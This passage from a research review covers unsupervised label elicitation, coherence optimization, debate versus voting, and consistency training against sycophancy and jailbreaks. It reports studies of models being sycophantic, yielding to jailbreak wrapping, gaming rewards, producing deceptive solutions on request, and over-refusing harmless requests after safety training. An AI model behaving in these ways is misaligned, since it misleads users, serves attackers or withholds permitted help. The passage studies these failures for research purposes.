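Swapping 0.9 and 0.1 leaves the loss unchanged, so the training can't determine whether a high number means "true" or "false". A more serious objection is that many prominent features other than truth satisfy the same consistency conditions, so the method often fails to find knowledge. *Unsupervised Elicitation of Language Models* (Wen, Ankner and colleagues, 2025) attributes this objection to a 2023 paper by Sebastian Farquhar and colleagues. For example, a probe might track what most people believe. If most people accept either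 a claim or its negation, the probe gives the accepted one a high probability and the other a low one, so its loss is close to zero even if it marks every popular misconception as true.

Hess and Levine suggest applying the coherence term to larger groups of related claims, with several wordings of each and probes at several layers of the model. They add that if the probes remain incoherent, the model may have no settled belief about the claims, or it may have one that the probes missed. More coherence rules would exclude more of the wrong features, but they might not exclude popular opinion, which can also be coherent.

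### Choosing labels that predict one another

Wen and colleagues' method, Internal Coherence Maximization (ICM), labels many examples together. An example might be a solution to a mathematics problem, which the method has to mark as true or false. It looks for a set of labels in which a pretrained model can predict each label from all the others, with as few contradictions as possible. The score for a set of labelled examples D is:

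U(D) = α × (sum of log P(label | its example and all the other labelled examples)) − (number of contradictions)

The number α sets the balance between the two parts. Under the rules about contradictions, two different answers to one mathematics problem can't both be right, and response A can't be better than response B while B is better than A.

Wen and colleagues illustrate the score with two pairs of statements. The first pair is "lying is more harmless than honesty" and its reverse, and the second is "cheating on software tests is more harmless than writing correct code" and its reverse. The rules require one true statement in each pair, which leaves four possible sets of labels. Marking honesty and correct code as more harmless scores well because each label helps the model predict the other. Marking lying and cheating as more harmless follows the same rules but scores lower, because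 the pretrained model has learned what "harmless" means. Contrast-consistent search has no comparable way to tell a set of labels from its opposite.

Checking every possible set of labels would take far too long, so ICM builds one up gradually:

1. It gives random labels to a few examples, typically eight.
2. It picks another example, or returns to one it has already labelled, and chooses the label that the model finds most likely given the others.
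3. If the new label contradicts an old one, it tries the consistent combinations for that pair and keeps the one with the highest score.
4. It accepts the change if the total score rises. If the score falls by d, it accepts the change with probability e^(−d/T), where T starts at 10 and shrinks as the search continues.

The fourth step lets the search escape a poor set of labels early on. A change that lowers the score by 10 has a 37% chance of being accepted when T is 10, but only about a 1 in 22,000 chance when T is 1.

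The third step, repairing contradictions, matters because they carry little weight in the score. Wen and colleagues start with α at 50. With natural logarithms, raising the probability of one label from 0.5 to 0.9 then adds about 29 points, while a contradiction subtracts only one or two. They found that many contradictions remained without the repair step. The search took two to four rounds per example on average. They then trained the model on the finished labels.

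### Comparison with human labels

The tests covered four tasks. In a task based on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, the model judged whether solutions were correct. TruthfulQA contains questions about common misconceptions, and the Alpaca task was to choose the more helpful and harmless of two responses. Wen and colleagues chose the fourth task, telling which of two blog posts a man had written, because people are bad at it.

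The table shows accuracy on test examples after training on labels from different sources. The contrast-consistent search column instead shows the accuracy of the probe itself, using its best layer and better direction.

| Task | Contrast-consistent search | Labels from GPT-4o | ICM | Labels from outside |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K solutions | 67.0% | 75.1% | 77.0% | 78.1% (correct labels) |
| TruthfulQA | 63.0% | 81.9% | 90.9% | 92.0% (correct labels) |
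| Alpaca | 53.0% | 65.2% | 68.0% | 65.5% (human labels) |
| Blog authors | not tested | 77.0% | 79.7% | 80.5% (correct labels) |

On three tasks, models trained on ICM's labels scored within about a point of models trained on correct labels. On the fourth, Alpaca, they beat models trained on human labels, but the reference answers were also human opinions. Each reference answer was the majority view of four people, while each human training label came from one person, so the result shows that ICM's labels were a better guide to the group's view than individual judgements were. On the blog posts, the five people the researchers hired were right only about 60% of the time.

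To test whether ICM's labels help only because most of them are right, Wen and colleagues randomly corrupted correct labels until they were as accurate as ICM's. Models prompted with ICM's labels did substantially better than models prompted with the corrupted ones. The researchers suspect that ICM's labels are closer to the model's own understanding of the task, and so easier for it to learn from.

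The questions may have appeared in the models' pretraining text. Wen and colleagues consider this unlikely to explain the results, partly because the models did little better than guessing when asked directly, scoring 48% on GSM8K, 50% on Alpaca and 60% on TruthfulQA. They were suspicious of their own results, so they repeated the experiments with a file that contained no labels. One of them also reproduced the findings with separate code and a different model.

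### An assistant trained without human labels

The same team then used a variant of ICM in training a chat assistant based on Claude 4 Sonnet. The variant splits the examples into parts, trains a copy of the model on all but one part, and uses that copy to relabel the part left out. The team used this method to label 5,000 pairs of responses by which was more helpful, harmless and honest. They trained a reward model, which scores responses, on these labels, then used its scores to train the assistant by reinforcement learning. For comparison, they trained a second assistant the same way with human labels of the quality Anthropic uses for its products.

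A third reward model, based on Claude 4 Opus, judged both assistants. They did equally well on average, but the assistant trained without human labels scored higher on chat and safety and lower on mathematics and code. Wen and colleagues suspect that the human labels were better on tasks with definite answers, where careful people make few mistakes.

Tests of the reward models themselves were less favourable to ICM. With Claude 4 Sonnet and 5,000 pairs, the reward model trained on human labels was more accurate on average. On two hard test sets, one in mathematics, it reached 66% while most of the others were close to guessing. ICM did better when human labels were scarce. Training on 5,000 pairs labelled by ICM beat training on 512 human labels by 6% with Claude 4 Sonnet and by 15% with the weaker Claude 3.5 Haiku.

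### When the labels come out wrong

Wen and colleagues designed one task to be impossible for ICM. They built pairs of poems in which the "better" poem was always the one that mentioned the sun, and told the model only to judge which poem was better. ICM did no better than guessing, because the model had not learned to treat mentioning the sun as a sign of quality in poetry. An AI booking agent would have the same difficulty with a traveller who hates early flights. It could label hundreds of pairs of itineraries coherently by price or journey time, but the labels would not reflect that traveller's preference.

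The method also depends on the strength of the pretrained model. On TruthfulQA, it did moderately worse than correct labels with the 8-billion-parameter version of Llama and roughly matched them with the 70-billion-parameter version. Starting the search from eight wrong labels instead of random ones lowered accuracy only moderately, since the search can revise early labels.

The researchers also removed the rule against contradictions. This made little difference on TruthfulQA, but on Alpaca the search nearly always gave every example the same label, much as some models trained on majority rewards learned to give every question the same answer. Identical labels are easy to predict, so they score well on the first part of the formula.

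### Coherence as joint predictability

Qiu, Ismail and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Improvement as Coherence Optimization*, offer a theory of why methods like ICM work. They use "coherence" to mean how probable a whole set of answers is under a pretrained model, which is different from obeying the rules of probability. For answers a₁ to aₙ, it is:

χ = log₂ P(a₁) + log₂ P(a₂ given a₁) + … + log₂ P(aₙ given all the earlier answers)

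The sum is the logarithm of the joint probability of all the answers. ICM's score differs slightly because ICM predicts each answer from both earlier and later answers.

Their example concerns the sauces that someone uses on burgers and on fries. Suppose the model assigns these probabilities to each combination:

| | Mayonnaise on burgers | Mustard on burgers | Another sauce on burgers |
|---|---|---|---|
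| **Mayonnaise on fries** | 0.30 | 0 | 0 |
| **Ketchup on fries** | 0 | 0.175 | 0.175 |
| **Another sauce on fries** | 0 | 0.175 | 0.175 |

If the model answers the two questions separately, mayonnaise is not the most probable answer to either. Mustard has a probability of 0.35 on burgers and ketchup has 0.35 on fries, while mayonnaise has 0.30 on each. But mayonnaise on both has a joint probability of 0.30, while mustard on burgers with ketchup on fries has only 0.175. Mayonnaise on both is therefore the most coherent answer, with a coherence of −1.74 compared with −2.51 for mustard and ketchup.

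Answering mustard and ketchup is more accurate here than the most coherent answer, mayonnaise twice, if accuracy means the share of questions answered correctly. By the model's own probabilities, mustard and ketchup would average 0.7 correct answers out of two, and mayonnaise twice would average 0.6. Mayonnaise is the better choice only for someone who needs both answers to be right.

Coherence also measures how briefly one can write the answers down. An efficient code uses shorter strings for more probable messages, and a message with probability p takes about −log₂ p bits. Before rounding up to whole bits, mayonnaise on both takes 1.74 bits, and mustard with ketchup takes 2.51. Answers that follow one pattern take fewer bits than unrelated answers, so maximizing coherence favours answers that follow a pattern the model has learned. Statisticians have long used penalties on description length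 to stop a model from memorizing its training examples.

### What the accuracy guarantee requires

Qiu and colleagues prove a guarantee for a learner that has correct labels for N questions, picked at random from a larger set. The learner chooses the answers that maximize accuracy on the labelled questions minus a penalty that grows with description length. Let B be the number of bits that the pretrained model needs to describe the *correct* answers to the whole set, and let δ be the accepted risk that the guarantee fails. Then, with probability at least 1 − δ:

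accuracy ≥ 1 − √( (2G + 2 log₂(1/δ)) / N ), where G = 2B + log₂ e

The guarantee improves with more labels and weakens as the pretrained model gives the correct answers lower probability. With 1,000 labels and a 5% risk of failure, the learner will get at least 77% of the questions right if the correct answers take 10 bits to encode using the model's probabilities. At 100 bits, the guaranteed accuracy falls to 36%, and at 250 bits there is no useful guarantee. For yes-or-no questions, the answers take 250 bits if the model gives each correct answer a probability of about 0.84, so the guarantee can be empty even for a fairly well-informed model.

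The formula gives no guarantee when N is zero. ICM's search uses no labels, and neither does the search in Qiu and colleagues' experiments. They argue that the supervision is already present in the pretrained model, so maximizing coherence alone should be roughly equivalent to the guaranteed method. They state this as a conjecture, support it with an informal argument, and say the proven results don't depend on it.

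The accuracy of the answers therefore depends on how well the pretrained model matches the source of the correct answers. Qiu and colleagues prove that, when the accepted risk is very small, the closest match gives the best lower bound on accuracy, and they regard a pretrained model as the best match available. They also warn that the method with the best lower bound isn't necessarily the most accurate in practice. A pretrained model most directly matches its training text, which, as Hofweber and colleagues pointed out, contains contradictions and popular errors. The definition avoids the philosophers' impossibility results only by making the more coherent set more probable according to the model, which need not make it more likely to be true.

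The search could settle on a set of answers that is coherent but false, such as a conspiracy theory. Qiu and colleagues argue that the pretrained model rules out most such sets, provided that the truth is more coherent than the average set drawn from the model. That condition seems too weak for a method that picks the most coherent set. Suppose the model gives one false set a probability of 0.4, the true set 0.3, and 30 other false sets 0.01 each. The true set meets the condition, since it takes 1.74 bits to encode and the average is about 3.04, but the search should still choose the false set that has a probability of 0.4.

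### Experiments and over-optimization

To find coherent answers, Qiu and colleagues use Gibbs sampling, a standard statistical method. The program picks one question, discards its answer, draws a new one given the current answers to all the others, and repeats this many times. In the long run, it visits coherent sets of answers more often than incoherent ones. But it changes one answer at a time, so it can get stuck. If the program starts with mustard and ketchup in the table above, it can never reach mayonnaise on both, because every route passes through a combination with zero probability. If those combinations had small positive probabilities, it would get there eventually.

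A faster version of the method replaces many answers in each round. In a test on GSM8K with a small model, Llama 3.2 1B, each run started with 100 unlabelled questions and lasted 40 rounds. Accuracy on 200 other questions rose from about 30% to between 38% and 40%, averaged over 100 runs for each setting. Meta, which developed the model, reports 44.4% for it on GSM8K. The prompts and scoring differ, so the figures aren't directly comparable, but the method may mainly have recovered ability that a better prompt would also bring out.

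In another experiment, a small model with 0.6 billion parameters judged GPT-5's solutions to advanced mathematics problems. GPT-5 wrote some as honest attempts and others, on request, to be wrong but convincing. When the small model judged solutions one at a time, it assigned higher probability to the deceptive ones. Qiu and colleagues then took groups of about five solutions to related problems and measured how much more probable the solutions were together than separately. The honest solutions scored higher on this measure, possibly because a false argument has to avoid true statements that related solutions contain. The researchers don't know whether the measure would detect deception that arises without a request.

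Pushing coherence too far made the outputs worse. In early runs on GSM8K, the answers sometimes collapsed into a narrow, inaccurate pattern, and the researchers reduced this by drawing half of the new answers from the starting examples instead of the current ones. Elsewhere, after many rounds, the text became unnatural to human readers but still scored well on automated tests.

The clearest case came from a set of 16 questions, 12 about science and four about emotional troubles such as losing a job. After 2,048 rounds with Claude 3.5 Haiku, the scientific answers had taken on the style of the emotional ones. A reply about photosynthesis included the phrase "the remarkable, infinite creativity of biochemical becoming". The answers had become more alike, and therefore easier to predict from one another, but they were no better as explanations. Qiu and colleagues acknowledge that they picked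 the set-up where this effect was strongest, and that it was less consistent in two others.

They recommend stopping early, using fewer unlabelled questions, or favouring the most coherent sets less strongly. Finding the right setting requires some way to measure accuracy or readability, so developers still need a small amount of outside information.

### Debate between models

Qiu and colleagues also interpret debate between models as a search for coherence. In their version, one copy of a model argues for a claim, another argues against it, and each repeatedly rewrites its argument in response to the other's. This is Gibbs sampling with two questions, "Why is the claim correct?" and "Why is it incorrect?" The debate tends toward a pair of arguments in which each copy anticipates the other's points, but someone still has to judge which side is right.

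Researchers also use "debate" to mean a process in which several agents answer the same question, read one another's answers, revise their own and then vote. In *Debate or Vote*, Choi, Zhu and Li (2025) tried to separate the effect of the discussion from that of the vote. They ran five copies of a model on seven sets of questions on subjects including arithmetic, medicine, logic and common sense. The table shows average accuracy when every agent could read all the others' answers.

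| Method | Qwen2.5-7B | Llama 3.1 8B |
|---|---|---|
| One agent | 72.0% | 62.0% |
| Majority vote, no discussion | 76.9% | 72.4% |
| Two rounds of discussion, then a vote | 73.8% | 69.3% |
| Three rounds, then a vote | 71.1% | 67.9% |
| Five rounds, then a vote | 70.5% | 67.6% |

Voting without discussion had the highest average for both models and also beat two other forms of debate. It required a third as many responses as two rounds of discussion. More discussion lowered the average further. With Qwen, five rounds left the group less accurate than a single agent, although the paper describes debate as consistently better than one agent.

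Much of Qwen's result comes from arithmetic, where voting scored 99% and two rounds of discussion scored 76%. Without arithmetic, both methods score about 73% with Qwen, while voting still leads by 2.5 points with Llama. Both are small models from 2024, though Choi and colleagues report a similar pattern with a 32-billion-parameter model.

They explain the result with a simple model of discussion, in which each agent keeps a tally for each possible answer and adds the answers it hears. Suppose five agents each have a tally of three for the right answer and two for a wrong one, so each gives the right answer with probability 0.6. Each agent then hears five answers (its own included), of which three are right on average, so its tally becomes six to four on average and the probability is still 0.6. A single discussion could raise it as high as 0.8 or lower it to 0.3, but these changes cancel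 out over many discussions. Mathematicians call such a process a martingale. A majority vote among the same five agents is right 68% of the time if their answers are independent.

The agents in this model count one another's answers but never weigh the reasons, so the model leaves out what people usually hope for from a debate. An agent that notices a mistake in someone's calculation would move toward the truth on average. Choi and colleagues found that debate improved when they gave correct answers more influence than wrong ones.

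Their results mean that even if debate is a form of coherence optimization, further rounds can make the agents' answers fit together better without making them more accurate. The two studies are compatible because Choi's agents all answered the same question, while the gains that Qiu and colleagues measured came from linking different questions. Aghazadeh and Pishro-Nik draw a similar distinction in their theory of agent networks. When independent agents all seek one answer, a vote is enough and communication hardly matters. Communication becomes useful when a task divides into connected claims that agents can check against one another. Five agents that have all read the same flight schedule gain little by discussing the arrival time in Lisbon, but an agent that knows the flight lands at 00:20 can warn the one planning to take the midnight train.

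## Training a model to answer the same way when irrelevant wording changes

A model can also respond inconsistently to two versions of the same request. It may answer a factual question correctly, but give a wrong answer when the user adds "I think it's B". Researchers call this tendency to go along with the user "sycophancy". Similarly, a model that refuses a harmful request may comply when someone surrounds it with fiction or other distracting text, a tactic called a "jailbreak".

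Consistency training teaches a model to respond to an altered ("wrapped") prompt as it would to the original ("clean") one. Like training on majority answers, it needs no labels, because the model's own response to the clean prompt is the target. But developers have to choose the clean prompts and the changes the model should ignore.

### Learning to ignore a hint

Chua, Rees and colleagues (2024), in *Bias-Augmented Consistency Training Reduces Biased Reasoning in Chain-of-Thought*, introduced a method with three steps:

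1. The model answers a clean question, usually with step-by-step reasoning.
2. A program adds a hint in favour of an answer picked at random.
3. Further training makes the model more likely to give its original response to the question with the hint.

The researchers trained GPT-3.5-Turbo, an OpenAI model from 2023, on 10,000 such pairs and an equal number of ordinary instructions. They then measured how much more often it chose a particular wrong answer when the prompt favoured that answer. For prompts that suggested the wrong answer, this difference fell from 23 percentage points to 3. Training on the same kind of responses without hints reduced it only to 16.

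The model also improved on eight biases it had not trained on. The average difference across them fell from 43 points to 27, while training without hints lowered it to 38. The model became much less likely to abandon a correct answer when asked "Are you sure?" (from 50% to 17%). But written arguments for a wrong answer and the order of the options still swayed it almost as much as before. Its answers also did not become more consistent when Chua and colleagues reworded the questions. An agent trained to ignore hints could still search the wrong date when a user writes "Friday AM" instead of "Friday morning".

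Accuracy on questions without hints fell from 62.9% to 61.5%. It fell more, from 52.4% to 45.0%, on tasks that required the model to repeat a user's mistakes. This may be an early sign that the model was learning to ignore text it needed.

### Matching the model's internal activations

Irpan, Turner and colleagues (2025), in *Consistency Training Helps Stop Sycophancy and Jailbreaks*, a study from Google DeepMind, compared this method with one of their own. Activation consistency training uses the model's hidden states, also called activations, as it reads the prompt. It minimizes this loss:

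loss = average of ‖h(wrapped prompt) − h₀(clean prompt)‖²

h is the list of activations at one layer and one position in the text, and h₀ is the same list from the original model. The squared double bars mean the sum of the squared differences. If each list had two numbers, 0.8 and 0.3 for the clean prompt and 0.5 and 0.7 for the wrapped one, the loss would be 0.09 + 0.16 = 0.25. The average covers every layer but only the text at the end that both prompts share. If the user writes "I think it's B" before a question, the training compares the activations for the question and skips those for the hint.

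The researchers first tested the idea without training. While a small model, Gemma 2 2B, read the wrapped prompt, they copied in its activations from the clean prompt. The model then avoided the suggested wrong answer 86% of the time, up from 49%. The training is meant to make the model produce activations like these by itself.

The two methods seem to change a model in different ways. In Gemma 3 4B, training on the model's clean answers moved the two sets of activations further apart, while matching the activations hardly made the clean answers more likely.

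### Effects on sycophancy

Irpan and colleagues trained four Gemma models and Gemini 2.5 Flash on questions in which the user preferred a wrong answer, then tested them on MMLU questions with and without a wrong suggestion. They also tried preference training, which rewards the response to the question without the user's suggestion and penalizes the model's response to the question with it. A third kind of training used responses from GPT-3.5-Turbo as targets, to show the effect of reusing old data.

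| Training | Gemma 3 27B, avoided the suggested answer | Gemma 3 27B, MMLU accuracy | Gemini 2.5 Flash, avoided the suggested answer | Gemini 2.5 Flash, MMLU accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 67.8% | 81.4% | 86.0% | 90.3% |
| Own clean answers | 79.5% | 82.3% | 89.2% | 89.1% |
| Matching activations | 80.1% | 83.3% | 86.7% | 87.8% |
| Preference training | 72.5% | 82.9% | 73.0% | 89.6% |
| Older model's answers | 73.0% | 79.7% | 81.4% | 66.4% |

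Both consistency methods raised resistance to suggestions by 10 to 15 points on all four Gemma models, mostly without reducing general accuracy. These results support the researchers' conclusion that the methods work equally well against sycophancy. On Gemini, however, the gain from matching activations was within the margin of error, and MMLU accuracy fell by 2.5 points. Gemini also had less room to improve.

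### Unsafe requests and over-refusal

For jailbreaks, the researchers kept only pairs in which the model refused the clean request but complied with the altered one. This left between 830 and 1,330 training examples per model. They then measured how often each model complied with unsafe requests on two test sets, and how often it answered harmless requests that look harmful on two others. The table shows the results for Gemini 2.5 Flash.

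| Training | Unsafe requests fulfilled, ClearHarm | Unsafe requests fulfilled, WildguardTest | Harmless requests answered, XSTest | Harmless requests answered, WildJailbreak |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 67.8% | 47.2% | 89.5% | 98.1% |
| Own clean answers | 2.9% | 8.4% | 77.9% | 73.1% |
| Matching activations | 52.2% | 24.0% | 81.4% | 95.2% |
| Preference training | 3.5% | 8.1% | 83.7% | 63.8% |
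| Older model's answers | 11.2% | 13.9% | 82.6% | 87.5% |

Training on clean answers prevented most unsafe responses, but the model then refused about a quarter of the harmless requests. Some of the safety gain may therefore come from the model becoming more likely to refuse anything that looks suspicious. This side effect was smaller on Gemma 3 27B, where unsafe compliance on ClearHarm fell from 76.4% to 11.0% and the share of XSTest requests answered stayed at 93.0%.

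The figures for harmless requests are rough, because the two sets contain only 86 and 105 requests. Irpan and colleagues expect that adding examples of harmless requests to the training data would reduce over-refusal, but they left these examples out to compare the methods in isolation.

### When the clean answer is wrong

Suppose the last train from Lisbon airport leaves at midnight. One model knows this and another believes it leaves at 1 a.m. Each gives its own answer in 90% of cases when asked directly, but in only 40% when the user suggests the other model's answer. The table shows what happens if training succeeds completely.

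| | Clean answer | User suggests | Right answers to the wrapped prompt, before training | Right answers to the wrapped prompt, after training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **First model** | Midnight (right) | 1 a.m. | 40% | 90% |
| **Second model** | 1 a.m. (wrong) | Midnight | 60% | 10% |

Training on the clean answer minimizes −log P, where P is the probability of that answer given the wrapped prompt. The loss falls from 0.92 to 0.11 for both models, so the training signal is the same whether it protects a right answer, as in one model, or entrenches a wrong one, as in the other. Irpan and colleagues acknowledge that their methods assume good behaviour on the clean prompt. For jailbreaks, they could check this by keeping only requests that the model refused. Checking factual answers would require the labels that the method is meant to avoid.

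The overall effect depends on whether the model or the user is right more often. Say a model is right on 80 of 100 questions and its users' suggestions are right on 60. If it follows a random half of the suggestions, it will average 70 right answers, so ignoring them all raises its score to 80. But if the model is right on only 40, ignoring the same suggestions lowers its score from 50 to 40. A test that uses only wrong suggestions can't detect this drop in accuracy.

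In *Consistency Training Can Entrench Misalignment*, a study from the UK AI Security Institute, Africa and Mani (2026) tested consistency training on models they had first trained to be sycophantic. That initial training used arithmetic problems in which the user's answer was always right and the model confirmed it. The models then tended to confirm wrong answers too. Matching activations raised the rate of sycophancy by a further 18.8 percentage points on average. Training on clean answers raised it by 10.0 points, but the direction of the effect varied too much between runs for the increase to be statistically significant.

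The same two methods cut reward hacking, in which a model exploits flaws in how its work is scored, by about 50 points. Africa and Mani suggest that consistency training suppresses bad behaviour that varies from prompt to prompt and strengthens behaviour that is already stable. They attribute the difference from the DeepMind results to the starting models, since a normally trained model's clean answers are usually not sycophantic. Their findings show that the method can go wrong, but they don't measure how often it does in ordinary models.

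### Tests on newer models and in new positions

*On-Policy Consistency Training Improves LLM Safety with Minimal Capability Degradation* (Han, Fujimoto and colleagues, 2026) repeated the sycophancy experiment on three newer open models. On average, the models gave the suggested wrong answer 15.4% of the time before training, 11.2% after training on clean answers, and 8.1% after training with a revised method. In the revised method, the model being trained writes its own response to the wrapped prompt. A frozen copy of the original model, given only the clean prompt, then scores each token of that response.

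Training on clean answers also lowered the scores of one model, OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b, by 15 to 35 points on three general tests. With the revised method, its scores stayed within about 7 points of the original scores. So the side effects aren't always as small as they were on Gemma and Gemini.

Gupta, Zhang and Jin (2026) make the most direct comparison in *Consistency Training Suppresses Cue Following Without Teaching Cue Selectivity*. They trained Gemma 2 2B and Llama 3.1 8B with four methods on the same data. Two were the methods DeepMind compared. The third, from *Consistency Training Along the Transformer Stack* (2026), matches the model's attention, meaning how much it draws on each part of the prompt. The fourth, from *Consistency Training while Mitigating Obfuscation via Rate Matching* (2026), rewards the model for choosing the hinted answer about as often with the hint as without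 it. It doesn't constrain the rest of the response, because training on whole responses can teach a model to stop mentioning a hint that still influences it.

All four methods made the models follow wrong hints less often, but the effect depended on where the hint appeared. In training, every hint came before the question. When Gupta and colleagues moved the hint to the end of the prompt, the methods that match activations or attention reduced the models' tendency to follow it by less than a tenth. Varying the hint's position during training made the clean-answer method work for hints at the end too, though on Llama it halved the benefit for hints at the start.

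### Losing good suggestions along with bad ones

Gupta and colleagues also tested correct hints. Before training, the models followed both correct and incorrect hints more than half the time on questions they got wrong without help. Training reduced the influence of correct hints about as much as that of incorrect ones. Gupta and colleagues report that Tang and Khanna (2026) found a similar loss in two larger reasoning models, which agreed less with users who suggested the correct answer.

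The researchers next used known answers to correct the training targets. The models kept more of the benefit from right hints, but they also resisted wrong hints less. This is partly because "I believe the answer is B" looks the same whether B is right or wrong, so a model can distinguish the two cases only if it already knows something about the answer. The experiment also used small models that answered with a single letter, and models that reason before answering may do better.

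A user who supplies evidence gives the model more information. In *Sycophancy Suppression Can Impair Rational Updating*, Ma, Zou and colleagues (2026) tested four small open models on four sets of questions. After each answer, the model received either a wrong suggestion with "Are you sure?" or a note containing evidence for the right answer. Llama 3.1 8B abandoned an average of 70.5% of its correct answers after the wrong suggestion and corrected 60.7% of its wrong ones after the note. It corrected only 53.9% when the same note was presented as the user's own opinion.

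The researchers then used preference training to make the models resist pressure. This worked in 12 of the 16 combinations of model and question set, but in 9 of those 12 the models became less responsive to at least one of the two forms of evidence. In the worst case, Llama 3.1 8B gave in to pressure 33 points less often on a fact-checking task, but accepted evidence about 50 points less often. Training models to resist pressure and respond to evidence at the same time improved both in 9 of the 16 combinations. Ma and colleagues didn't test either of DeepMind's consistency methods, which may reduce responsiveness to evidence by a different amount.

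*Is Sycophancy a Form of In-Context Updating?* (2026) found the same link without any training. Models that adopted users' wrong claims more often also made better use of correct ones, with a correlation of 0.90 among open models. Telling a model not to be sycophantic tended to lower both tendencies.

### Deciding which differences should not matter

Consistency training can't be used to find out which changes are irrelevant, because it teaches the model to ignore every difference between the two prompts. The following changes to the Lisbon request need different responses.

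| Change to the user's request | What the agent should do |
|---|---|
| "Friday AM" replaces "Friday morning" | Book the same flight |
| "I think the last train is at 1 a.m." | Keep its answer for now, but check the timetable |
| "The operator's page says 1 a.m. from this week" | Open the page and change its answer if the notice is there |
| "I'd rather arrive in the evening" | Look for a later flight |

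Only the first change is always irrelevant. If a developer used the third as a wrapped prompt, the agent would learn to dismiss a valid correction, much as some household agents keep searching for an object they have already seen. Requests that might be unsafe need similar judgement. A user's claim to be a nurse may be a good reason to answer a question about drug doses, or it may be a lie. *Consistency Training Along the Transformer Stack* reaches the compatible conclusion that consistency helps only when what is made consistent matches the failure the developer wants to fix.

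Nearly all of this evidence comes from single questions and requests. *One Task, Many Interfaces* (2026) applies consistency training to agents that use tools, treating differences between software interfaces as irrelevant. These differences are safer to treat this way than differences in a user's wording, because the agent should make the same booking whichever interface it uses. However, an agent that learned to ignore too much of its interface could miss an error message.

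When a prompt includes a user's suggestion, a developer can reward correct answers instead of unchanged ones. Gupta and colleagues cite Qian Wang and colleagues (2026), who trained models on hints that were right half the time and rewarded correct answers whether the hint was right or wrong. Those models still performed well when the hint was right. This method needs known answers, so it loses the main convenience of consistency training.
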